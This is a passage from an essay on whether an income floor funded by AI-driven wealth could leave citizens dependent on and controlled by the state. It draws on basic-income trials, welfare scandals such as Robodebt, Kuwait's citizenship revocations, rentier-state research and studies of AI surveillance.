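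There is some evidence that the money led recipients to see work as more important, and even as something that government programmes should require. The German recipients were no more supportive of basic income than their control group. So receiving a guaranteed income may not be enough to make people defend it politically, although they might feel differently about a permanent public entitlement than about a temporary gift.

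Evidence from the Eastern Cherokee covers a longer period. In the 1990s, the tribe opened a casino in North Carolina and began distributing part of the profits to every adult member, regardless of income or employment. Researchers happened to have been following the mental health of local children since 1993, including children from families outside the tribe, who received no payments. Akee, Copeland and colleagues matched the children and their parents to public voting records (*Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, 2018).

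The dividends had no effect on the parents' turnout, and the researchers could rule out an effect as small as 3 percentage points. But among children from the poorest families, turnout in adulthood rose by about 8 to 20 points, depending on their age and the measure of voting. In the published version, *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (2020), Akee and colleagues conclude that voting depends heavily on abilities that people acquire long before voting age. An income floor might therefore take 15 or 20 years to change who votes, and a three-year trial with adults would miss that change.

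The Cherokee dividend also differs from the other payments because the tribe owns the business that funds it, and members elect the tribal government. This makes the dividend closer to an ownership stake than to a gift from a distant funder, so its effects might not carry over to a payment that recipients had no say in. The researchers counted votes in American public elections, not tribal ones, so they did not measure whether members used their power over the payer.

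The source of the money may matter for adults as well. OpenResearch notes that earlier studies found political effects from government payments, and suggests that people may respond more to what they think the government has done for them than to the income itself. Finland's experiment offers some support for this. It paid recipients roughly the same amount as before, but the state stopped supervising them. Salomo Hirvonen, Jerome Schafer and Janne Tukiainen found that the experiment raised turnout in municipal elections by about 3 percentage points. In the official survey, recipients also reported more trust in institutions and more confidence that they could influence society, but fewer than a third of recipients and only about a fifth of the comparison group responded.

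Losing an income can also keep people from voting. Schafer (2021), in *Making Unequal Democracy Work*, linked tax and voting records in a large northern Italian municipality over four elections. Turnout fell by 3 percentage points when households stopped earning any taxable income. A guaranteed income would prevent this if people don't vote because they are short of money, but it might not if they lose interest in politics because they no longer have colleagues, a union or a reason to follow arguments about wages.

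Voter turnout is only a rough measure of collective self-government. Tocqueville imagined citizens who voted regularly but remained under the same guardian state. No experiment has examined whether a population that lives on payments can change the rules of those payments, which is the question that matters for managed dependency.

### Why trials cannot settle the question

Participants knew that most of the payments were temporary. A 30-year-old who leaves her job for three years has to explain the gap to employers when the money runs out, so a trial probably understates how much less people would work on a lifelong income. In the American trial, the fall in work grew over time, but recipients seemed to catch up with the control group towards the end and did more to find jobs. GiveDirectly's 12-year payments are a better guide to long-term behaviour, though a Kenyan village with few formal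 jobs is very different from an automated rich country.

Recipients also did not have to fund the payments or persuade anyone else to do so. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* reports that around 140,000 private donors paid for the German study. In the United States, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments. Altman had promoted the project because he thought AI might make some form of basic income necessary. Separate research grants paid for the analysis, and the results gave campaigners little support, so there is little reason to think that the money biased them. But because the funding came from outside, the experiments did not include the political conflict over raising taxes or choosing between the payments and public services such as hospitals.

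All the trials took place in economies that needed workers. The American payments came when wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly. The German trial excluded people on long-term unemployment benefits, the closest present-day equivalent to people who have lost their jobs to automation. Both trials added money to what participants already earned, raising household income by about 40 per cent in the United States and by 46 to 110 per cent in Germany. In managed dependency, the payment would be most of what people had. Finland tested something closer to that, but with a benefit of 560 euros and for only two years.

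Small trials also leave the rest of society unchanged. If 107 people in a country of over 80 million receive a basic income, landlords don't raise rents and employers don't redesign jobs. The recipients' friends still go to work, which may make free time lonelier than if everyone had it, or more enjoyable because it is rare. GiveDirectly avoids part of this problem by paying whole villages, but the surrounding economy doesn't change.

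Dependence is the hardest thing to test. To find out how much people would put up with to keep their income, researchers would have to let the payer stop it at will and then watch how recipients behaved. No ethics board would approve that, but governments have often had this power over people who rely on their payments.

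## How can an income floor be used to control people?

A government can gain power over the people it pays without threatening to stop the payments. It can attach conditions to the money, decide who is eligible, let inflation shrink the payment, or restrict what the money can buy. Governments have done all of these, sometimes to control people and often for other reasons, such as saving money. By the standard of non-domination, a government's motive matters less than whether anyone could have stopped it from acting.

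### Conditions and automated checks

Someone has to check each condition on a payment, and a recipient who has followed every rule can still lose her money if the check is wrong. In Australia, the checks went wrong for more than four years under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Unemployment benefit there depends on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's data showed annual income. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) describes how the Department of Human Services relied on "income averaging", which spread a year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights.

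Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses his job, and truthfully reports no income while he claims benefits in the second half. Averaging his income over the year makes it look as though he earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while he was unemployed. The department would tell him to repay money he had been entitled to, unless he could find payslips that were sometimes years old. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, and at its peak the automated system sent about that many letters a week.

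The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The number of people who paid debts they did not owe is good evidence of how hard the scheme was to resist. Some recipients went hungry and some killed themselves. In June 2026, a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, which brought the government's total costs to more than A$2.4 billion (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)). The scheme was meant to save money, but these costs exceed the total debts it raised.

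In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which ran from about 2005 to 2019, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraudulently claiming a childcare allowance. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could oblige a family to repay a whole year's allowance, so some families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, a self-learning model helped officials choose which applications to examine, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials could not see why the model had flagged a particular family. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its discriminatory use of nationality data, and the government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

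Neither scheme used advanced AI. Robodebt relied on simple division, and most of the Dutch harm came from people choosing to interpret the law harshly. A capable AI system could have read the payslips and avoided the Australian error. But it would also make checking cheap, and the cost of checking is one of the main limits on how many conditions a government can enforce today. An agency that has to pay a caseworker to find out whether Marta spent her week looking for work will not ask about much else. If software could check for a few cents, the agency could also ask whom she lives with, how much she drinks and where she was on Saturday.

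### Deciding who is eligible

Kuwait ties benefits to citizenship, a status the government can take away. *Kuwait's mass citizenship revocations explained* (The National, 2025) lists these benefits as health care, education, public-sector jobs, subsidised housing and utilities, interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations. Since March 2024, the government has been reviewing every citizen's file and withdrawing citizenship on a scale unprecedented in the country.

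Kuwait's government says it is removing people who obtained citizenship by fraud or secretly hold a second nationality. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* found that most of those affected had become citizens legally, above all foreign-born women who had married Kuwaiti men. An independent tracker cited by the magazine counted 71,059 withdrawals by mid-April 2026, or 4.6 per cent of all citizens. A Kuwaiti academic told the magazine that the total could reach 250,000 to 300,000 if it includes the wives, children and grandchildren who got their citizenship through those people. Official figures are lower, and the nationality committee has stopped including overall totals in its statements. Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026) reports that another 415 people lost their citizenship in a single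 day in October, reportedly including a billionaire.

Losing citizenship can cut off a person's money immediately. One grandmother learned she was no longer Kuwaiti when her card failed after an exercise class. The authorities had frozen her bank account (The New Arab's *'Stateless overnight'*). A widow who lived on a state allowance told New Lines Magazine that she might not be able to pay her rent.

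The government then offered some of the benefits back. In August 2025, the social affairs ministry promised that women who had lost their citizenship would keep their benefits if they had "regularised their status". According to The National's *Foreign-born women stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship to retain benefits, ministry says* (2025), this meant complying with the authorities during the process. The interior minister said that the women would get their privileges back only "if their security file is clean". Benefits the women had held by right now depended on their behaviour. They seem to have understood this, as most of those New Lines Magazine approached agreed to an interview but then withdrew or asked the magazine to delete what they had said.

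There is also some evidence that the Kuwaiti government uses its power to revoke citizenship against critics. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights, which campaigns on such cases, reports that the blogger Mansoor Al-Muhareb tried to deliver a list of political demands to the Kuwaiti embassy in London at 1 p.m. on 28 July 2026 and had lost his citizenship by 8 p.m.

The campaign grew out of an old quarrel over who counts as a real Kuwaiti and who may vote, and is not mainly about benefits. If anything, that makes it more relevant to an income floor. Every income floor needs some rule about who belongs, and in Kuwait people lost their livelihoods as a side effect of a quarrel about identity.

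Alaska once tried a much milder way of ranking its residents. The state pays each of them a yearly dividend from the Permanent Fund, which it built up from oil and mineral revenue. In 1980, the legislature decided to pay people according to how long they had lived there. *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree, 2017) recounts that the US Supreme Court found this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The first dividends, paid in 1982, were $1,000 each. In Kuwait, by contrast, no court may review a decision about nationality, because a decree of April 2026 makes every such decision an act of sovereignty. Under the same decree, people who lose their citizenship also lose all benefits they acquired through it (KPMG, 2026).

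### Letting the payment shrink

A government that wants to spend less on a payment can leave the amount unchanged while prices rise. A fixed sum loses half its value in about 23 years if prices rise by 3 per cent a year, and in less than four years if they rise by 20 per cent a year.

In December 2010, Iran began paying nearly every citizen 455,000 rials a month to make up for higher prices after it cut subsidies on fuel and bread. The payment was worth about $45 at the time, and a typical household's payments came to more than a quarter of its income. The program was one of the closest things to a basic income that any country has tried. But the government left the amount unchanged through more than a decade of high inflation, and by 2021 the payment bought roughly a tenth of what it had at first. In May 2022, the government replaced it with larger payments that excluded the richest tenth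 of the population.

Iran's leaders had also tried to cut the payments openly. In 2014, President Hassan Rouhani's government urged people who didn't need the money to give it up, but about 73 million people, more than nine in ten Iranians, signed up to keep it. Inflation then reduced the payments' value. The government does not seem to have planned this as a way of weakening people. It was short of money, partly because of sanctions, and raising the payment would have added to inflation unless it found new revenue. Recipients still lost most of their income floor, without any decision they could have challenged.

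Alaska's politicians had to cut the dividend in public. By law, the state takes 21 per cent of the fund's net income over the last five years, transfers half of that, and divides it among eligible residents. In 2016 the legislature followed this formula and approved an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker, facing a severe budget shortfall, vetoed about half, so each eligible resident received $1,022. A serving state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the money should be paid out automatically.

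In August 2017, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs. The state constitution forbids permanently reserving revenue for a particular purpose. Voters made an exception in 1976 for money going into the fund, but the court held that it did not cover the fund's income. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend each year, and the governor can veto it. The plaintiffs complained, in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*, that the legislature and governor could now ignore a law that required the payments.

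Alaska's dividend formula is still law, but lawmakers have set the amount themselves since 2016 (Chilkat Valley News). In 2026, they approved $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, when the formula would have paid about $3,800 (Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*). A family of four therefore received about $10,400 less than it would have under the formula. The basic $1,000 dividend is also the same amount as in 1982, although American prices have more than tripled since then.

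Calling this an abuse would be unfair, because the fund pays for more than half of the state's ordinary operations and legislators spent the money they withheld from the dividend on schools and other services. Keithley (2026), in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, objects that the cut works like a tax that falls hardest on families with little other income, since rich and poor lose the same amount. Alaskans can settle that argument by voting. Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, which could mean that voters have some influence over politicians, or that politicians have found an easy way to please voters. Both may well be true. But a resident who relied on the formula to plan her life would have badly misjudged her income, and she could not have lived on $1,200 a year in any case.

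### Restricting what the money can buy

Programmable money is digital money whose issuer has built in rules about its use. An issuer could make it expire after 30 days, or have it work only in food shops, within a certain distance of the recipient's home, or for people who are not on a list. None of this is technically difficult, because a payment system already records the date, the type of shop and usually who is paying. With a programmable payment, such as an instruction to pay a supplier when a parcel arrives, the owner of the money chooses the rule, rather than the issuer.

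The simplest way to control people through an income floor is to limit where and when they can spend the money, and China has tested such limits. In October 2020, Shenzhen gave 50,000 residents, chosen by lottery, 200 yuan each in the central bank's digital currency. They could spend it at about 3,400 shops in one district, and the city took back whatever they had not spent within a week. Nobody depended on the gift, which was meant to promote the currency, so the trial showed little more than that expiry dates work.

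Several Western authorities have ruled out programmable public money. The European Central Bank has repeatedly promised that a digital euro would not be programmable, and the European Commission's 2023 draft law would forbid it. The Bank of England and the British Treasury said in 2023 that they would not program a digital pound to limit what people could buy, although private firms could offer such functions to customers who wanted them. In the United States, a January 2025 executive order barred federal agencies from issuing a central bank digital currency.

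A welfare ministry can control how people spend their benefits with just a bank card. Campaigners who fear programmable money often focus too much on central banks, whose promises cover only the currency. From 2016, the Australian government put 80 per cent of many recipients' benefits in several trial areas onto a debit card that they could not use for alcohol, gambling or cash withdrawals. Many of these recipients were Aboriginal. The national auditor twice found that officials had not shown that the card worked. The Labor Party promised to abolish it, won the May 2022 election and closed the scheme in March 2023, though compulsory restrictions continued for many people in the Northern Territory.

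Milder restrictions are common. About 40 million Americans receive food assistance on a card that cannot buy alcohol or most hot meals, and in 2026 several states began excluding soft drinks. Since 2024, German law has allowed local authorities to pay asylum seekers through a card, and many authorities limit cash withdrawals to 50 euros a month.

Limits on what people can buy with a benefit become more dangerous as the benefit makes up more of their income. Voters may reasonably prefer to pay for food rather than beer, and a person who cannot buy lemonade with one part of her income has not lost much freedom. Americans on food assistance usually have some other money, and people on restricted cards can sell groceries to a neighbour for cash. But if the card held all of a person's money and shops no longer took cash, the software that blocks a bottle of wine could also block a train ticket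 to a demonstration.

### What stopped the abuses

Robodebt should have ended much sooner than it did. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunals ruled against the use of income averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued. An appeal would have brought the question before a level of the tribunal that publishes its decisions, but the department did not appeal. When a woman took her case to the Federal Court in early 2019, the government recalculated her debt as zero, which made the case moot. A second woman's case forced the government to concede in November 2019 that the debts were unlawful. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the official inquiry also criticised two watchdogs, the offices of the ombudsman and the information commissioner.

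Voters were even slower to respond. The governing coalition won the May 2019 election while Robodebt was still running and widely criticised. A new government set up the inquiry only after the coalition lost in 2022. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* calls the inquiry a key election commitment. The inquiry heard 115 witnesses and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

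In the Netherlands, the courts made things worse for years. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court upheld the rule that a parent whose claim contained a small error had to repay the entire benefit. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, with two persistent members of parliament, made the documents public. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats in the election two months later.

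Officials inside both systems also raised concerns in 2017. Colleen Taylor, who worked on Robodebt cases, warned her superiors that the department was in effect taking money from its customers. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, recommended in a memo that it compensate a group of parents. Neither warning stopped anything at the time, but both later helped show that senior officials could have known.

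If machines ran the whole administration, there would be no one like Taylor or Palmen to see individual files and be shocked by them. Automation removes this safeguard first. Journalists would also lose their best sources, though they could still talk to recipients who were not afraid to speak.

Human officials also kept both schemes going. The Australian inquiry heard that bureaucrats had ignored serious questions about whether Robodebt was legal. A well-designed AI system might have refused to send the first letter, and it could have kept a complete record of every decision for a judge to read. A government that wanted honest administration could probably get more of it from machines than from people. But the same government would choose the system's instructions and decide who may see the records. A government with something to hide could change the instructions overnight without having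 to persuade thousands of employees to go along with them.

Judges could still hear cases if administration were automated. They would need a law that lets people sue, a way to find out how the system decided, and a government that obeys the verdict. Kuwait removed the first of these by decree, without using AI. People there can complain through an online portal, but the cabinet appoints the committee that considers their complaints.

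Elections might protect recipients better than they did in 2019, when Robodebt had affected only a small minority of Australians. If nearly everyone depended on the income floor, a government that mistreated all recipients would be mistreating most of the electorate. But it could still mistreat one group at a time and keep the rest content. Elections also protect recipients only if the government still has to listen to voters. Theorists of the rentier state, which lives mainly on revenue such as oil income rather than on taxing its citizens' work, have reason to doubt that it would.

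### The case for an unconditional payment

Much of this favours a UBI. Robodebt could not have happened with one, because officials would have had no fortnightly incomes to check and no overpayments to calculate from them. The Dutch tax authority could ruin families over a signature because the allowance depended on their income, their hours of childcare and their own contributions. A UBI depends on little more than whether the recipient exists and lives in the country, so officials would have far less information to get wrong or use against somebody. For people worried about the state's power over the poor, means-tested welfare is a greater concern than a UBI, partly because it is already in place and UBIs mostly are not.

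This argument is right about conditions, and an unrestricted cash payment would also remove spending rules. But the argument is much weaker on the other two routes to control. Alaska's dividend has no income or work requirements, yet politicians still cut it to less than a third of the amount due under its formula. Iran's payment went to nearly everyone for years while it lost most of its value. In both countries, the power lay with the people who set the amount, who don't deal with recipients directly.

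The power to cut a universal payment is usually easier to resist than a caseworker's power over one person's benefits. A caseworker can single out one woman, and her neighbours may never hear of it, whereas a universal cut affects everyone on the same day, including people with lawyers and newspaper columns. A rule that raised the payment in line with average income would also make it harder for a government to let the payment gradually fall behind, at least if something stronger than an ordinary statute protected the rule.

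Even a UBI would need a register of the people entitled to it, and whoever kept the register could remove a name. Today, someone who wrongly loses a benefit may have wages, savings or another benefit to live on while she appeals. If the UBI had replaced all of these, being removed from the register could leave her with nothing, however generous the payment was.

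## What power do citizens keep when the state no longer needs their work?

Governments have usually had practical reasons to listen to voters, because they needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service. Automation could remove all of those reasons. No country has gone through that yet, but dozens have depended on revenue from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and political scientists have argued for decades about how this affected them.

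### Why rulers shared power

The sociologist Charles Tilly traced many of the rights of European citizens to war. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he described rulers who needed recruits, food and money for their armies. People resisted when rulers took these by force, so bargaining was often easier. Subjects paid taxes and fought, and rulers accepted parliaments with a say over taxes and later took on duties such as schooling. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Tilly when they argue that states serve people partly because states need them. They add that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff the security services.

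Being needed by the state did not always give people bargaining power. The tsars needed Russian peasants as soldiers, but still tied them to the land and conscripted them for 25 years of service. Merchants in the trading cities of western Europe got better terms because they could hide their money or move it elsewhere.

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson ask why nineteenth-century elites gave poor people the vote when they could have given them money. In a simple example, workers can seriously threaten a revolution in only one year out of ten, and a revolution would gain them 100. The elite could offer them 20 a year not to revolt. But workers would expect the payments to stop once the danger had passed, so the offer would be worth only 20 to them, and they would revolt. If the elite gave them the vote, and they used it to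 tax the rich by 15 a year, they would gain 150 over the ten years, more than a revolution would bring. Earl Grey, whose government passed Britain's Reform Act of 1832, said he was reforming to prevent the necessity of revolution.

By this argument, if workers could threaten revolution every year, they would trust the elite to keep paying them, and the elite could avoid giving them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps to explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, had social insurance before it became a democracy. If workers could never threaten revolution, the elite would not need to offer them payments or the vote.

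### The intelligence curse

Rentier-state theory, which grew out of studies of Iran and the Arab oil producers, describes governments that have less need to bargain with their citizens. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) set out the usual account in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*. Oil brings the government a large income that doesn't come from taxes. The ruler uses it to keep taxes low and public spending high, which dampens demands for democracy, and to spend heavily on the armed forces so that they stay loyal.

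Some experimental evidence suggests that taxpayers watch their government more closely. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) describes a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers. A treatment about taxation led villagers to monitor public officials more, while one about windfall revenue did not.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the theory to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. Like oil, AGI would take immense capital to develop. A few companies and states would probably control it, and they would not rely on people for revenue, so Drago and Laine expect them to stop investing in people. For example, parents may always want a human teacher for their children, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has little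 financial reason to fund the school.

Drago and Laine also suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes to tell whether this is happening. In 2022, that share averaged 11.5 per cent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. As AI companies' profits grow, rich countries' dependence on corporate taxes could approach or exceed those two countries' dependence on oil.

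They expect most people to end up living on charity at best, partly because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a universal basic income might fall behind its rivals. This future is bleaker than managed dependency, and oil states have produced both.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares two small autocracies that were very poor in the 1970s and later had about the same resource revenue per person.

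| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource revenue per person, 1995–2014 | Slightly above $8,000 | Slightly above $8,000 |
| Ruler | Sultan Qaboos, from 1970 | Teodoro Obiang, from 1979 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

By 2010, a child in Equatorial Guinea was about twelve times as likely to die as a child in Oman. Eibl and Hertog call the Equatorial Guinean figures infant mortality, so the two countries' figures may not be exactly comparable. Outside the security services, Equatorial Guinea hardly had a functioning state, and the president's small circle kept the oil money.

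Sultan Said, who ruled Oman when it discovered oil in the 1960s, hated debt and refused to share the new wealth. He thought schools produced rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". In his 1968 budget, 75 per cent of spending went to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education.

A revolt broke out in Oman's southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and three years later its leaders became openly Marxist and set out to liberate the whole country. Most of their followers cared more about hunger and oppression than about Marxism. When a second group attacked the army in the north in 1970, the sultan's son Qaboos and his British backers overthrew the sultan. British records show that both feared a revolution and saw development as the way to prevent one.

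Government spending more than doubled by 1971. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 to 68 by 1973. Qaboos also kept expanding the army, since oil let him pay for both. By 1976, his forces had defeated the rebels.

Eibl and Hertog conclude that oil-rich rulers provide welfare when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government. A separatist movement does not have the same effect, because welfare will not satisfy people who want their own country. Rulers without oil may be just as frightened but often cannot afford to buy off the population.

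The comparison is somewhat unfair to Equatorial Guinea, because Qaboos had oil money for far longer. Oman began exporting oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea's large revenues started only in the mid-1990s. Even so, Equatorial Guinea had been rich for about 15 years by 2010, and Oman opened 65 schools in three years.

Eibl and Hertog also tested their explanation on countries around the world. They compared countries where a serious movement against the regime had appeared with a weighted combination of countries where none had. In oil-rich countries facing a movement that wanted to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than expected over the following 15 years, and access to health care and education became more equal. They found no consistent improvement in oil-poor countries or after separatist revolts. The effect seemed to come from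 left-wing movements, which tend to demand redistribution.

These results come from a small number of countries, and revolts do not happen at random. One rival explanation is in *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* (Bellinger and Fails, 2021), which finds that oil does more harm to children's survival under autocrats who expect a short time in power and spend the money on their supporters. Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea for 47 years, so this explanation fits it poorly unless he expected a coup for much of that time.

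Omanis gained a great deal of real freedom from clinics and schools, but almost no power to govern themselves collectively. Repression also increased after such revolts in Eibl and Hertog's data, so rulers seem to have used force and welfare together.

Drago and Laine doubt that this sort of bargain can last, because a ruler who has bought off his people can return to repression. Oman is evidence against this view. Its left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the state has kept providing generous services for about half a century. Cutting a popular programme can itself give opponents a cause. Omanis could also still frighten their government. When they protested in 2011, Sultan Qaboos promised 50,000 jobs and a monthly payment for job seekers.

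### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Ross thinks oil reduces democracy. From 1960 to 2008, the period he examined, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully transitioned to democracy. A statistical review of 29 studies also found that oil reduced democracy.

Haber and Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800, which avoids blaming oil for older differences between countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources, and many of the tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

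Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it, and five times as often as the larger producers.

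Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in how Haber and Menaldo interpreted their evidence. Haber and Menaldo had noticed that most resource-rich countries became more democratic over time, and took this as a sign that resources did no harm. But countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy, so oil may have slowed democratization even where it didn't prevent it.

The reply is convincing for recent decades. But many of the largest oil producers are Middle Eastern monarchies, so it is hard to separate the effect of oil from the region's history. Schmoll and Swenson report in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that scholars still disagree about whether a general political resource curse exists, although they see substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises autocracies.

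AI's effect on citizens' power may therefore depend on who collects the profits. A few companies could keep them, as oil companies did before the 1970s. Governments would not then become rentiers, but the companies might, and citizens cannot vote them out. The size of the profits may matter too. Kurtz's *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* examines data on more than 3,800 large oil fields and finds the harmful political effects only where oil is cheap to produce and therefore very profitable. AI may be less profitable than people expect, because fierce competition could keep AI companies' profits low, though the owners of scarce chips would still do well.

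Oil can also make people richer while weakening their democracy. Smith (2013, *The Resource Curse Exorcised*) studied major discoveries since 1950 in countries that had not been rich in resources before. Incomes and education levels rose and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions weakened. This looks more like managed dependency than the poverty Drago and Laine predict.

### Countries that were already democratic

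Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press, when it discovered oil. It put its oil revenue into a public fund that was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote. They credit Norway's success to good government and warn that few countries could copy it.

Norwegians had another advantage. If oil supplies about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, most of the rest has to come from people and businesses in the ordinary economy. Norwegians can still strike, and their government would lose revenue it needs if they stopped paying tax. Because it has always needed their work, their experience doesn't show how it would treat them if it didn't.

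*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared 12 countries whose oil discoveries had peaked, so that they were finding less new oil each year, with countries that had not reached a peak. Each of the 12 was matched with a weighted mix of countries that had been similar beforehand. After the peak, the 12 countries' democracy scores were on average 8 per cent lower than those of their comparison groups. But scores did not change significantly in India or Colombia, which were already highly democratic.

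Drago and Laine cite this study as evidence that strong democracies can escape the resource curse. Two countries are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since neither has ever depended on oil as the Gulf states do. Guyana, which has fewer than a million people and began producing oil in 2019, is a tougher test. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally transformed Guyana's politics, although a few years may be too little time to tell.

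The damage to a democracy could also be too gradual to show up in such scores. Ross reviews seven studies of regions and towns in countries that hold elections, including the United States, Brazil and India. All seven found that windfalls kept elected officials in office longer. In Brazil, candidates for mayor also became less educated, and in mineral-rich parts of India, candidates with criminal records won more often.

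Ross's review also reports that non-tax revenue was associated with higher social spending in autocracies but with lower taxes on elites in democracies. If AI revenue followed a similar pattern, democracies might use it for tax cuts for the people who owned the machines rather than for an income floor.

### When the state pays its citizens

A democracy could tax its AI companies and pay everyone a generous income floor. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would create a new weakness by making the state, rather than the economy, responsible for protecting people. An economy that needs workers and customers has to serve people to some extent. Once it no longer needs them, people have to rely on the government for what the economy stops providing, just as the government is losing its own reasons to listen to them.

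The earlier budget example shows how far power could shift from citizens to the state. With a labour share of 60 per cent and no income floor, a tax strike by workers would cut government revenue by four fifths. With a labour share of 10 per cent and a floor, it would cut revenue by only 8 per cent. In the second case, people earn 6 from work after tax and receive 20 from the state. Anyone without capital would therefore get about three quarters of their income from the government, and a late payment would hurt nearly everyone.

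Kulveit and colleagues see a similar problem with other remedies. A government could regulate manipulative AI content to protect people, but the same powers would help it control what people read about the government. Giving voters more direct control over the state would reduce that risk, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to anyone who used AI to manipulate voters.

The Nordic countries pay generous benefits and are among the most democratic countries in the world, so receiving money from the state doesn't make people powerless. But the people who receive Nordic benefits also pay for them, mostly at different times in their lives, and the state could not afford the benefits if they stopped working. If AI profits funded a guaranteed income, the state would no longer need the recipients' work to pay for it.

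Fear of violence may give governments a selfish reason to be generous, at least for a time. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent violence, while giving away a small share can trigger it. Direct payments to people work best. That motive would weaken if governments no longer had to fear violence.

### Coercion without mass cooperation

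In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd obeyed an order to fire on crowds. The next day, many of them mutinied and joined the revolution, and the tsar abdicated within a week. Kulveit and colleagues point out that police and soldiers come from the population they control. A government that treats their families badly may lose their support, and individual officers can ignore an order they find repugnant. Machines have no families, and they would refuse an order only if the way they were built or trained made them refuse.

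Surveillance without AI takes many people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million. About one person in 60 worked for it, and the regime still fell. AI could read messages and watch cameras at a small fraction of the cost, and a ruler who used it would have far fewer people to keep loyal.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of nearly three million Chinese government contracts with news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. They found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology and better cameras after unrest in their area.

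Beraja and colleagues then used the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather in the street, to test whether the purchases reduced protest. When the weather favoured protest, unrest rose less in places that had already bought the technology. The companies that won these contracts also later developed more software, including products for commercial customers, so the government's fear of protest helped the industry grow.

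The study relies on reports of unrest, so some of the apparent decline could be a decline in reporting. The technology also helped human police rather than replacing them. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The protests were probably not the only reason, since the restrictions were expensive and had stopped containing the virus. Police later traced some of the protesters through their phones. Surveillance of this kind has so far made protest riskier but not impossible.

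Drago and Laine expect more capable AI to leave citizens unable to threaten the state with revolt. They think states could spot nearly every serious threat early and defeat armed uprisings with cheap autonomous drones. Citizens could then no longer gain better services the way Omanis did, when Sultan Qaboos built schools to avoid a revolution that could have overthrown him.

Weapons have changed the balance between rulers and subjects before. In a companion essay in *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine write that bronze was so scarce that it could equip only a small elite of chariot riders, who dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, so power spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

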